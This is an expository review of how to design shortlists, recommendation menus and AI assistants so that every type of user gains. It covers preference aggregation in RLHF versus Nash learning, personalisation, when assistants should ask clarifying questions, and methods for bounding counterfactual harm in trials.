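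Li and Zhu assume that the unmeasured values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If two options' unmeasured values have a correlation of ρ, the higher of the two is expected to be σ√((1 − ρ)/π). This is 0.18σ for near-duplicates (ρ = 0.9) and 0.56σ for unrelated options (ρ = 0). Replacing a near-duplicate with an unrelated option is therefore worthwhile even if the new option scores somewhat lower. If it scores 0.2σ lower, the average score of the pair falls by 0.1σ, but the user still gains about 0.29σ overall.

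Each added option helps less than the one before. The gain from the unmeasured part can't exceed σ√(2 log k) for a list of k options. If the options are unrelated, the gain is 0.56σ for two options, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten. Li and Zhu assume the user always picks the option she values most, but if her choices are noisy, the best list is shorter.

The kind of variety that works best depends on how the user's unmeasured opinions vary between options. Li and Zhu describe three cases, in each of which only the unmeasured part matters:

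- If the system has no reason to think she will like one kind of option more than another, it should offer all kinds equally often.
- If she is likely to feel much the same about similar options, it should offer the extremes, because anything in between adds little.
- If she may feel quite differently about similar options, it should cover the whole range, with more options near the ends. (The proof of this case is for lists of two.)

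Their method draws each option independently, which is convenient when there are too many possibilities to enumerate but wastes places on a short list. If the best policy is to draw from two extremes with equal probability, a list of two will show the same extreme twice half the time. A designer who can choose the pair directly should show one of each.

In simulations, generative curation came closer to the best possible choice than methods based only on measured quality or on generic differences between options. In the abstract of the August 2025 version, Li and Zhu call this improvement consistent and also mention real-world studies. A later version describes its real example, dividing Atlanta into six police patrol zones, more cautiously. One of the generated plans resembled the plan the police department adopted, but the researchers had no data on how much the department valued any of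 the plans.

### Menus of model characters

The same question arises when people choose between AI models. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 adults in the United States how an AI system should respond in ten scenarios. Each scenario set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. A participant's profile is the share of their consistent choices that favoured each value. The researchers also gave the scenarios to AI models and compared the profiles of 23 of them with the participants'.

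The models were much more alike than the people were. About 37% of participants put helpfulness or autonomy first, but none of the models did. The average distance from a person's profile to the nearest one on offer was 0.226 with the 23 models and 0.217 with three profiles designed for the purpose. With a single profile at the average of all participants, it was 0.274, so offering the 23 models instead reduced this distance by only 17.5%.

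Three profiles therefore did better than 23, but only by 4%. The researchers fitted the three profiles to the same participants they tested them on, while the companies behind the 23 models had other aims. Nobody has used a model with any of the three profiles, so "better" here means closer on a questionnaire. The comparison also assumes that everyone ends up with the model that suits them best.

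The paper's main measure gives a more striking but less convincing result. It multiplies a person's weight on each value by the model's weight and adds up the products. By this measure, three models that each put all their weight on one value (safety, honesty or autonomy) reduce the average shortfall from 0.140 to 0.032. But the measure can give an extreme model a higher score than one that matches the person exactly. If a person gives safety 30%, equity 10% and the other three values 20% each, a model with the same weights would score 0.22, while a model with all its weight on safety would score 0.30.

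The questionnaire couldn't detect a single-value model that answered consistently. Each value appears in four of the ten scenarios, so a model that always chose safety, and answered the other six scenarios consistently, would have a safety weight of 40%. The highest safety weight among the 23 models was 39%. The measure therefore compares real models, whose weights the questionnaire limits, with hypothetical models without that limit. When Mitic and colleagues used distance instead, the best pair of single-value models was 3.6 times as far from people's profiles as the 23 real models.

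Even by the main measure, the three single-value models increase the shortfall for people who put equity first, 7.6% of the sample, from 0.175 to 0.215. A different set of three keeps every group's average shortfall to 0.093 or less, but raises the overall average from 0.032 to 0.045.

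## Learning what users want, and when to personalise

In the three-type example, the designer knew that half of the users wanted A, 30% wanted B and 20% wanted C. A real designer has to estimate the user types, their shares and the strength of their preferences from people's choices, and those choices include mistakes.

### Telling tastes from mistakes

Suppose 1,000 users each choose once between two options, and 700 pick the first. Everyone might prefer the first option but pick the second by mistake 30% of the time. Or 70% might prefer the first and 30% the second, with nobody making mistakes. Showing only the first option would help everyone in the first case, but would remove the favourite of 30% of users in the second. We can't tell these cases apart from one choice per person, however many people take part.

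A second choice from each person can distinguish the two populations. A user in the first picks the same option twice with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while every user in the second picks the same option both times. Most real populations lie in between, and the designer can estimate the mix by fitting a model with several types of user to the repeated choices.

Identifying a particular user's type takes more choices. If she picks her preferred option 75% of the time, the majority of her choices will match that preference 84% of the time after three choices, 90% after five and 95% after nine.

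These figures assume that her mistakes are independent. A user who remembers her last answer may repeat it, and so seem more certain than she is. Tastes can also vary from day to day, so the viewer who usually wants comedy but sometimes wants action looks inconsistent without making any mistakes.

### How strongly people care

Repeated choices also show how strong a preference is, but only relative to the user's noise. A person who picks the same film every time may care about it a great deal, or she may just be good at judging films. To compare her with someone else, the designer has to assume that both are equally noisy or find other evidence, such as what each would pay. (Willingness to pay has its own problem, since it also depends on income.)

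Rankings don't show how strong a preference is. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) puts all voters on a common scale to keep one voter's extreme preference from outweighing everyone else's.

Scoring everyone's preferences on the same scale can make it hard to see who loses most when an option is left out. Suppose two diners both rank salmon first, but one likes her second choice almost as much and the other is allergic to everything else. If salmon is missing from the menu, the Borda count gives both diners the same one-point loss. A designer could tell them apart by asking which options each would refuse.

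### What pooled training optimises

Developers of language models often learn preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of two answers they prefer. The developer finds the scores that best explain all the comparisons, then trains the model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. The scoring step treats the comparisons as if they all came from one person whose choices are somewhat random.

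Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied what happens when they come from people with different tastes. Each user in their model values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses between two options by the Plackett-Luce formula, which for pairs is called the Bradley-Terry model. The parameter b measures accuracy, so it is the inverse of the noise β used earlier. (The paper calls it β.)

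In this model, the fitted scores rank options by the share of comparisons they win. If nothing keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour, training therefore leads it to the option that wins most often, which may not have the highest average benefit. The table gives an example with b = 5.

| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of X | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
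| Value of Y | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| How often they pick X over Y | 82% | 1% | 57% |

Pooled training chooses X, although Y is worth more on average. Minority users care more than three times as much as majority users about getting their preferred option, but they pick it only about 1.2 times as often (99% of the time, compared with 82%). Choice rates can't exceed 100%, so a very strong preference leads to nearly the same choices as a moderate one.

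With many choices from each user, the designer could recover the differences in value from these percentages. A shortlist with room for both options would also avoid the problem here, with an average benefit of 0.47. But when there are more options than places, the designer still has to decide which ones to include.

### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit under the method

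In the example, this ratio is 0.30/0.21, or about 1.4. A method's overall distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population, given unlimited comparisons.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

when there are many options. The proof imagines a small minority that values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority places a tiny value on every option except the special one. With the right group sizes, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other, so the data contain no clue as to which one is special. At b = 5, that option is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other.

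Gölz and colleagues proved that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. The table compares it with RLHF when neither method has to stay close to the model's original behaviour.

| b | How often a user picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
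|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as users become more accurate, because accurate users nearly always pick the option they prefer, whether they care a little or a lot. The exact distortion of RLHF is unknown, but for large b it is at least about b, twice that of Nash learning.

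The difference is larger when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with b, and it has no limit for some ways of choosing which pairs people compare. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same distortion as RLHF in this theoretical model. The guarantee for Nash learning doesn't change.

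A better guarantee doesn't help in every case. In the example with X and Y, Nash learning also chooses X, because X wins most comparisons. The methods differ in the next example, adapted from Gölz and colleagues, again with b = 5.

| | Value to 95% of users | Value to 5% of users | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Suppose R is unavailable, perhaps because the original model almost never produces it. P is then better than Q and beats it in 69% of direct comparisons. But if people compared P and Q with R 50 times as often as with each other, Q would win 6.1% of its comparisons and P only 5.5%, because the small group nearly always picks Q over R but has no preference between P and R. RLHF therefore favours Q, while Nash learning uses the direct comparisons and chooses P. An online shop could make the same mistake as RLHF if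 its customers had compared every product with a bestseller that then sold out.

These are worst-case results, and a real population may lose far less. They also assume that all users are equally accurate. The limit on what any method can achieve applies when each user provides only one comparison. With more comparisons per user, a method that looked for patterns within each user's answers might do better, although Gölz and colleagues do not provide one.

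### Giving different users different lists

The conflict between objectives arises because everyone shares one list. Song and colleagues mention perfect personalisation as a limiting case, in which each user has a system that matches her preferences. If the system in the three-type example knew each user's type, it could show everyone a pair that includes her favourite. Every type would get 0.75, so the list with the highest total welfare would also satisfy uplift. (The system still shouldn't copy a user's whole ranking if that pairs her favourite with an option she confuses with it.)

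In practice, the system has to guess a user's type from clues such as her past purchases. Suppose a clue points to the right type with some probability, and is otherwise equally likely to point to either of the other two. The table shows the pairs that maximise total welfare.

| How often the clue is right | Pair shown | Type A | Type B | Type C | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Always A and B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
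| 60% | A and C if the clue points to C, otherwise A and B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.645 |
| 100% | The user's favourite and one other | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the 60% clue, every type does better than the 0.25 it would get alone, and total welfare is higher than with any fixed list. The 40% clue makes no difference, because type C is so small that the user is still more likely to be type B even when the clue points to C. The clue affects the list only if it is right more than 43% of the time. A designer who wants every type to gain could still act on the weaker clue and show C whenever it points there. Type C would then get 0.30, the same as with the 60/40 lottery, and total welfare would be 0.59 instead of 0.57.

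*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the designer specifies in advance, such as age groups or experts, and that can overlap. The algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and shows each user a weighted combination of the mixes for her groups. After each comparison, it updates the mixes for all of that user's groups. Every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The guarantee approaches a distortion of 1 if the members of a group share a favourite and the system is free to show it.

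They also found that their guarantee requires fewer comparisons if one option in each pair comes from what the system would currently show. The number required then grows with the number of options rather than the number of pairs, which reduces it by a factor of five for ten options.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served of six groups, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.12 for serving a coffee at random and 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Training on the whole population raised average benefit but left several groups worse off than a random coffee would have. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, so the algorithm might do less well with groups chosen without looking at any ratings.

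The guarantee compares each group with the best fixed mix for that group, not with what its members would get by choosing alone. A designer who wants uplift would have to make the second comparison separately.

### A gain for every group that gives its data

Personalisation requires people to reveal something about themselves, and they may get nothing in return. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, proposed two conditions for using data about groups in medical predictions. If R is the expected error for the members of group g, the conditions are

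R(g's own predictions) ≤ R(predictions from a generic model)

R(g's own predictions) ≤ R(predictions meant for any other group)

Developers train the generic model without the group data. The first condition means that no group loses by giving its data, and the second means that no group would do better by pretending to be another. If both hold, people can expect the best predictions by reporting their group truthfully.

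Many models don't meet these conditions. In a model that screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. But it raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. A common cause is that a simple model corrects for age and sex separately, so it predicts poorly for groups in which the combination matters. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the standard method on six clinical datasets and found that, in four of them, at least one group had significantly more errors than the conditions allow.

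If personalisation makes predictions worse for a group, the simplest remedy is to give that group the generic predictions. Training a separate model for each group sometimes works better, but small groups may have too little data. No remedy that involved retraining worked on every dataset.

The same approach works for shortlists. If a generic list satisfies uplift and no type does worse with its personalised list than with the generic one, every type still gains. The designer has to check this for each type rather than for broad groups, as with uplift in general.

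*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) proposes models that let people decide whether to share their data. Those who share can expect better predictions, and the rest get a generic model's predictions. The choice matters most for sensitive information such as HIV status, where the harm from a leak could outweigh the benefit of a slightly better prediction.

It can be hard to show that every group gains from personalisation. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) judge personalisation by the smallest gain of any group, and prove that with small groups or many personal attributes, no test can reliably detect such a gain. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 10,000 people would average about ten people per group. A designer who asks for fewer attributes can give stronger evidence that sharing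 them is worthwhile.

### Competing providers

So far we have assumed that the designer wants to help users. But a company, such as a drug manufacturer whose assistant advises doctors on treatment, may have other aims. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether competition can protect users from such companies.

In the model, each provider first commits to rules for how its assistant will converse. Each user then picks the provider that is best for her, talks to its assistant and decides what to do. The main condition, weak market alignment, requires each provider's interests to divide into a separate part for each user. It also requires each user's interests to be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her, with no negative weights, so no single provider's interests have to match hers.

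If providers can set different rules for each user, every user does almost as well in every equilibrium as she would with a fully aligned provider. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing only its own rules. A user's interests are a weighted sum of the providers' interests, so any change that makes her better off must also benefit at least one provider in its dealings with her. That provider can offer her the change and win her over.

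This can fail if each provider must use the same rules for all users. An offer that wins over one user also goes to all the others, and may lead some of them to do things the provider doesn't want. Collina and colleagues constructed an equilibrium in which the providers withhold so much that users learn essentially nothing useful. With some further assumptions, the result can still hold for identical rules under a stronger condition, which requires each provider in some subset to have interests close to a weighted sum of the users' interests.

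The researchers tested both conditions on survey opinions, with language models as providers and demographic groups as users. The weak condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added models. Errors were about 40% larger for the strong condition. The test provides little evidence about real markets, because resembling a group's opinions is different from having a commercial interest in what the group buys.

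The result also depends on users knowing which provider is best for them. The "fully aligned provider" in the comparison has only the information that all the providers share, so users may miss what one company alone knows. Competition is also essential. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single informed party can tailor what it reveals to exploit each person. Personalisation could therefore leave users worse off if they have no real alternative.

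### Filling in what users leave unsaid

Most requests to an assistant leave out many details. A user who asks for a picture of a robot under a tree hasn't specified the robot's colour or the kind of tree. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, FORC 2026) models how an assistant should fill in such details and when it should ask.

Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Any one of her preferences may differ from her group's with probability p. The assistant asks about k details and guesses the rest, and the user's benefit is

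n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

so each question costs her as much as one wrong detail. To maximise the average benefit, the assistant should work out which group she probably belongs to and fill in everything to suit that group.

Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority and p is 5%. The formula gives these results:

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 details, no questions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
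| 10 details, one question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 30 details, no questions | 28.5 | 1.5 | 25.8 |
| 30 details, one question | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

With ten details, asking no questions is best on average, but minority users get almost nothing they want. Asking one question would give everyone 8.1. With 30 details, the question also raises the average, because the answer helps the assistant fill in more of them. Questions are less useful when p is high, because the assistant can then infer little about a user's other preferences from her group.

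A designer who cares about inequality should often have the assistant ask users more questions. Park and colleagues used the sushi rankings to simulate an assistant that had to work out which two of ten kinds of sushi each person liked best. With a lower penalty per question, asking four questions gave the highest average benefit, but the best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality and ten with an even stronger one.

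In the theoretical model, however, the best number of questions eventually falls back to zero, because the researchers measure inequality between final outcomes rather than between the groups' averages. With extreme aversion to inequality, the result depends on the unluckiest possible user, whose every unrevealed preference is the opposite of the assistant's guess. Questions burden her without preventing that outcome. A designer who compares the expected outcome for each type of user, as uplift does, would not reach this conclusion.

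Guessing also makes people's work more alike, because an assistant that asks nothing gives the same details to everyone who makes the same request. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Gao, 2024) summarises a model by Castro, Gao and Martin in which users decide how much effort to spend explaining what they want. A journalist with a common style accepts the first draft, while one with an unusual style has to spend longer correcting it. Both end up with work closer to the average than they would have written alone. If developers then train new models on this work, the effect reinforces itself.

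In the same model, removing unusual styles from an assistant's repertoire lowers the average benefit in the long run, because the majority gains little and the minority loses a lot. As a remedy, Gao suggests making it easier for people to express their preferences. The result is theoretical and does not measure how similar people's work has become.

### When to ask

A question is worthwhile if users gain more from the improved list than they lose by answering. Suppose that in the three-type example the app always shows two options, and users know which of A, B and C they want when asked. If answering lowers each user's welfare by c, on the scale where her favourite is worth 1, asking everyone gives a total welfare of 0.75 − c. The best fixed list without a question gives 0.60, so a designer who maximises total welfare should ask if c is below 0.15. A designer who requires uplift can get just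 under 0.575 from a lottery without asking, so should ask if c is below about 0.175.

With the clue that is right 60% of the time, the assistant can ask users only when it is unsure, instead of asking everyone.

| Clue points to | Share of users | Chance that the best pair leaves out her favourite | Gain from asking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 0.075 |
| B | 32% | 12.5% | 0.094 |
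| C | 28% | 21% | 0.161 |

If each question lowers the user's welfare by 0.10, the assistant should ask only when the clue points to C. Total welfare is then 0.662, compared with 0.65 if it asks everyone and 0.645 if it asks nobody.

The wording of the question affects how much effort it takes to answer and how good the answer is. Park and colleagues suggest asking whether an email should open with a greeting or go straight to the subject, rather than whether it should be polite. Letting people choose between examples may also help, as in Ellis and Huang's experiment. If answers are often wrong, asking is worth less than the table shows.

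Asking questions selectively still misses some users. The clue points to A or B for 40% of type C users, so they get neither a question nor a list that includes C. An assistant that guesses should therefore also show users what it has assumed about them and let them correct it.

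## Testing whether users gain

The results in the earlier sections rest on assumptions about how people choose, so a designer should test a shortlist with real users before relying on those results. Help from an algorithm is often less useful than expected. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2021 review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of the articles.

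### Running a trial

A trial that can show whether users gain has four steps:

1. Record what participants choose without the system, several times if possible.
2. Assign them at random either to the shortlist or to the full set of options.
3. Score each outcome by how much the participant values it on reflection.
4. Report the results for each user type as well as on average.

The choices made in the first step let the designer sort participants into types before the shortlist can influence them. The designer shouldn't also use these choices as the baseline, because a user classed as type C for picking C has a perfect record by definition. The group without the shortlist provides a fair baseline because participants are assigned to it at random.

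Clicks are a poor measure of whether users gain. When a type C user sees only A and B, she still clicks on one of them, so the list has a perfect click rate even though it gives her nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, add that people's choices also reflect temptation and habit. It is better to have participants rate their choice after using it, as MovieLens members did with films. Both groups should answer the same question after the same delay, since people may talk themselves into liking whatever they picked.

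Measuring results for each type requires many participants. In the three-type example, the 60/40 lottery raises a type C user's chance of getting her favourite from 25% to 30%. A trial needs about 1,250 type C users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. If type C makes up 20% of participants, that means about 6,200 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 25% to 75% would take about a dozen type C users in each group. Asking each participant to choose several times reduces these numbers, though by less if people tend to repeat their mistakes.

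### What an average conceals

Suppose 60% of participants choose well alone and 75% choose well with the list. Two very different populations could produce this average improvement.

| | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choose well either way | 60% | 35% |
| Choose well only with the list (helped) | 15% | 40% |
| Choose well only alone (harmed) | 0% | 25% |
| Choose badly either way | 25% | 0% |

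More participants wouldn't help tell these populations apart, because a trial that tests each person once shows how they choose with the list or without it, but not both. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, the trial reveals the outcomes in each group but not which outcomes belong to the same person.

If a is the share who choose well alone and u the share who choose well with the list, then

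max(0, a − u) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(a, 1 − u)

A user is harmed if they would have chosen well alone but choose badly with the list. The share of users harmed therefore can't exceed a, the share who choose well alone, or 1 − u, the share who choose badly with the list. If fewer users choose well with the list than without it, the share harmed is at least the difference, a − u.

Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that these limits are the tightest possible when the designer knows nothing else about the participants. If the designer knows some of their characteristics, applying the formula to each group and averaging the results can give a narrower range. In the next table, half of the participants have experience with the product and half do not.

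| | Choose well alone | Choose well with the list | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 95% | 80% | 15% to 20% |
| New | 25% | 70% | 0% to 25% |
| All | 60% | 75% | 7.5% to 22.5% |

The overall averages are the same as before, but now we know that the list harms at least 7.5% of participants. The bounds still don't identify which participants it harms.

Kallus applied the method to an experiment on job counselling in France. Moving unemployed people from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average share who found work within six months. The number harmed could have been zero based on the averages alone, but including the jobseekers' characteristics raised the lower limit on that number above zero, so the change would have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

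Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single number. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, use a characteristic that predicts how people do without the treatment but doesn't otherwise change its effect. Suppose experience is such a characteristic. The list then harms the same fraction h of those who would have chosen well alone in both groups, and helps the same fraction b of those who would have chosen badly. The table gives two equations:

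0.95(1 − h) + 0.05b = 0.80

0.25(1 − h) + 0.75b = 0.70

The solution is h ≈ 0.19 and b ≈ 0.66, so the list harms 0.19 × 60%, or about 12% of all participants. But the assumption is doubtful if tastes differ. A list that leaves out C harms every type C user who would have chosen well without the list, and may harm nobody else. Using a characteristic that is more common among type C users would therefore give the wrong answer.

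### Harm on a single occasion

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) instead makes an assumption about how people choose from lists. The paper studies systems that give a person a shortlist of labels for a picture and require her to pick one. Counterfactual harm occurs when she would have picked the right label without the list but picks a wrong one from it.

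Their definition starts from a choice someone made alone and compares it with what she would have picked with the system. This lets a designer estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues starts from a choice made with the system, so the designer would have to deploy the system first and might harm people by doing so.

The stronger of their two assumptions is counterfactual monotonicity. Take two lists that both contain the right answer, where the shorter list is part of the longer one. If a person picks the right answer from the longer list, the assumption says that she would also have picked it from the shorter one, with everything else unchanged. Choosing alone means choosing from the longest list of all. The system can therefore harm someone who chooses well alone only by leaving out the right answer, and

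harm rate = share of choices in which she is right alone and the list leaves out the right answer

The Mallows and Plackett-Luce models satisfy this assumption if the user has the same noisy ranking in both situations, because removing options doesn't change the order of the rest. The assumption fails if the system removed an option that had been helping her, such as a plainly worse version of her favourite that made the favourite look good. It also fails if she makes new random errors each time. No experiment can verify the assumption, because nobody can observe the same choice both with and without the list.

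The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, requires only that people are at least as likely to pick the right answer from the shorter list. A designer can test this by randomly assigning people lists of different lengths. The assumption gives a range for the harm rate. The lower limit is the harm rate above, and the upper limit adds the share of choices in which people are wrong without the list although it contains the right answer. The upper limit holds because harm requires people to be wrong with the list, and when the list contains the right answer, they are wrong with it no more often than without it.

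The table applies these methods to the list {A, B} in the three-type example, where 25% of users choose well alone and 60% choose well with the list.

| What the designer has | Share of choices harmed |
|---|---|
| Trial results, average only | 0% to 25% |
| Trial results for each type | 5% to 25% |
| Unaided choices and the weaker assumption | 5% to 65% |
| Unaided choices and the stronger assumption | 5% |

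Results by type prove that the list does harm, because type C users drop from 25% to 0%. The weaker assumption gives a wide range here because most users choose badly on their own, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide. The stronger assumption gives an exact figure, but it could be too low. If users made new errors each time, the true figure would be 10%.

### Keeping harm below a chosen rate

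Straitouri and colleagues also show how to limit harm in advance, using a method called conformal risk control. An image classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The list contains the label with the highest score and every other label that scores at least 1 − λ. It usually has one label at λ = 0 and has all of them at λ = 1.

The designer first collects n choices that people made alone, with the right answer for each. For any λ, the designer counts the cases in which the person was right but the list would have left out the right answer. If this count is h(λ) and the highest acceptable harm rate is α, the method finds the smallest λ for which

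(h(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 recorded choices and a limit of 5%, the list may leave out the right answer in at most nine of the cases that people got right. The method adds 1 to this count to allow for the next user, whom it assumes will be harmed. With fewer than 99 recorded choices, it can't certify a limit of 1% for any list, even the full set of options, which harms nobody.

Under the stronger assumption, the expected harm rate for a new choice is then at most α, and longer lists are also safe. This bound holds on average over possible samples of recorded choices, so an unlucky sample can produce a list that does more harm. The new users and options must also resemble the recorded ones, so a shop that changes its catalogue every week would have to keep collecting unaided choices.

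A second version of the method needs only the weaker assumption. It splits the limit between the two parts of the upper bound, one of which falls as the list gets longer while the other rises. This version is hard to use when people often choose badly on their own. If they are wrong 23% of the time, keeping the rising part below 5% means leaving out the right answer in most of the cases they get wrong, which defeats the purpose of the list.

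### Accuracy and harm in two sets of predictions

The researchers tested the method on people's attempts to identify distorted photographs, with 16 possible labels. The first dataset contains 32,431 answers from 145 people working without help. It has no answers from people using lists, so the researchers estimated those with a statistical model. The second dataset contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used lists, for one level of distortion. For each of 50 random splits of the images, they used a tenth to set λ and the rest to measure the results.

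In both datasets, every degree of narrowing caused some harm, and accuracy traded off against harm. The list lengths that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. The method usually kept harm below the limit, but it often rejected lists that would also have met it. Larger samples of recorded choices reduced this problem.

The harm figures in these main results depend on the stronger assumption, even in the second dataset, where the accuracy figures come from people who used the lists. Both datasets use the same collection of photographs, so their agreement is weak evidence about other tasks.

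### A limit on harm compared with uplift

This guarantee is about individual occasions, while uplift is about the average outcome for each type, so the two can rank systems differently. The table shows how often each list harms users in the three-type example, under the stronger assumption.

| What the system shows | Type A | Type B | Type C | All users | Does every type gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
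| A and B | 0% | 0% | 25% | 5% | No |
| A and B 60% of the time, A and C 40% | 0% | 10% | 15% | 6% | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes |

A designer who limited harm to 5% would accept the fixed pair and reject the lottery, although only the lottery benefits every type. The limit allows the system to harm the same people repeatedly if there are few of them. A type that makes up 1% of users can add at most one percentage point to the total, even if the list always leaves out its favourite. Straitouri and colleagues warn that controlling the average may lead to disparities between demographic groups. One remedy is to set a limit for each type. If that limit were 15%, the designer would accept the lottery and reject the fixed pair.

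Uplift is also easier to test. A randomised trial estimates each type's average outcome with and without the list, so it needs no assumption about how the same person would have chosen in the other group. The drawback is that a type can gain on average and still do worse on many occasions, as type C does with the lottery.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different objection. It describes three hypothetical ways of dealing with tuberculosis and ranks their outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

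| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utility, which can't produce a cycle. If utility equals the rank of the outcome, all three options have an average utility of 3.5.

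A designer who kept replacing one shortlist with another could have the same problem. Comparing every list with users choosing alone avoids it, because each list then has a single harm rate. The problem also disappears in the top-item case. Each outcome there is a success or a failure, so the list that helps more people than it harms always has the higher average.

### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, directly tested narrowing in an experiment with 1,600 people. Each played ten rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. The player puts out one burning tile per turn. The round ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. The researchers paid everyone for their time and doubled the pay of the top 10%.

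An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile. The system let the player choose only among tiles whose scores were close to the best one, with a parameter ε setting how close, and faded out the others. At ε = 1, the player could choose any burning tile, and near ε = 0 she usually had to take the agent's first choice. The system also added a little randomness to the scores so that a small change in ε changed the options only slightly.

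The researchers tried values of ε across the whole range, with about 400 rounds for each value, and gave each participant a random mix. People did best when ε was about 0.1. The researchers also designed an algorithm to find the best value with fewer rounds. It tests the midpoint of each part of the range, drops the parts that do clearly worse, divides the rest in half and repeats. When they ran it on the experiment's data, it came closer to the best value than testing the whole range evenly with the same number of rounds.

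At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the agent alone. These percentages appear to refer to reductions in losses, because the measure of performance is roughly the score minus 100. A player who would have lost 40 tiles without help would lose about 28 with it, which raises her score by 20%, from 60 to 72. The advantage over the agent calls for more caution, because the researchers seem to have picked the best setting from the same rounds in which they measured its advantage, and this tends to exaggerate a small difference.

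The main results are averages and distributions over rounds, with no breakdown by participant. Scores with the system were better across the whole distribution, but this doesn't show that every player gained. A skilled player could have scored worse with it while weaker players gained enough to hide the loss. The experiment also wasn't set up to find such players, because with about 400 unaided rounds among 1,600 people, at least three quarters of participants never played without help.

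Every player had the same degree of narrowing, although a skilled player might need less. The researchers suggest varying ε with the state of the game. A designer who wanted every type of player to gain could also vary ε by player, after recording how well each one plays alone.

### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess compared different kinds of advice and included a separate group that received none. Each of 1,083 participants made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Whether the applicant was good depended on both. The advice covered one applicant at a time rather than offering a shortlist, and participants could ignore it.

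| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction from personality type | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, withheld in uncertain cases | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications jobs | 81.6% |
| Advice designed for those jobs, withheld in uncertain cases | 80.1% |

All engineering applicants were good, and participants could see this themselves. The most useful algorithm therefore ignored them and gave the best advice for the other two jobs. Someone who always followed its advice would have made more mistakes than with the most accurate algorithm, but participants often overruled it on engineers. A designer who tested only the algorithms' accuracy would have chosen a less useful one.

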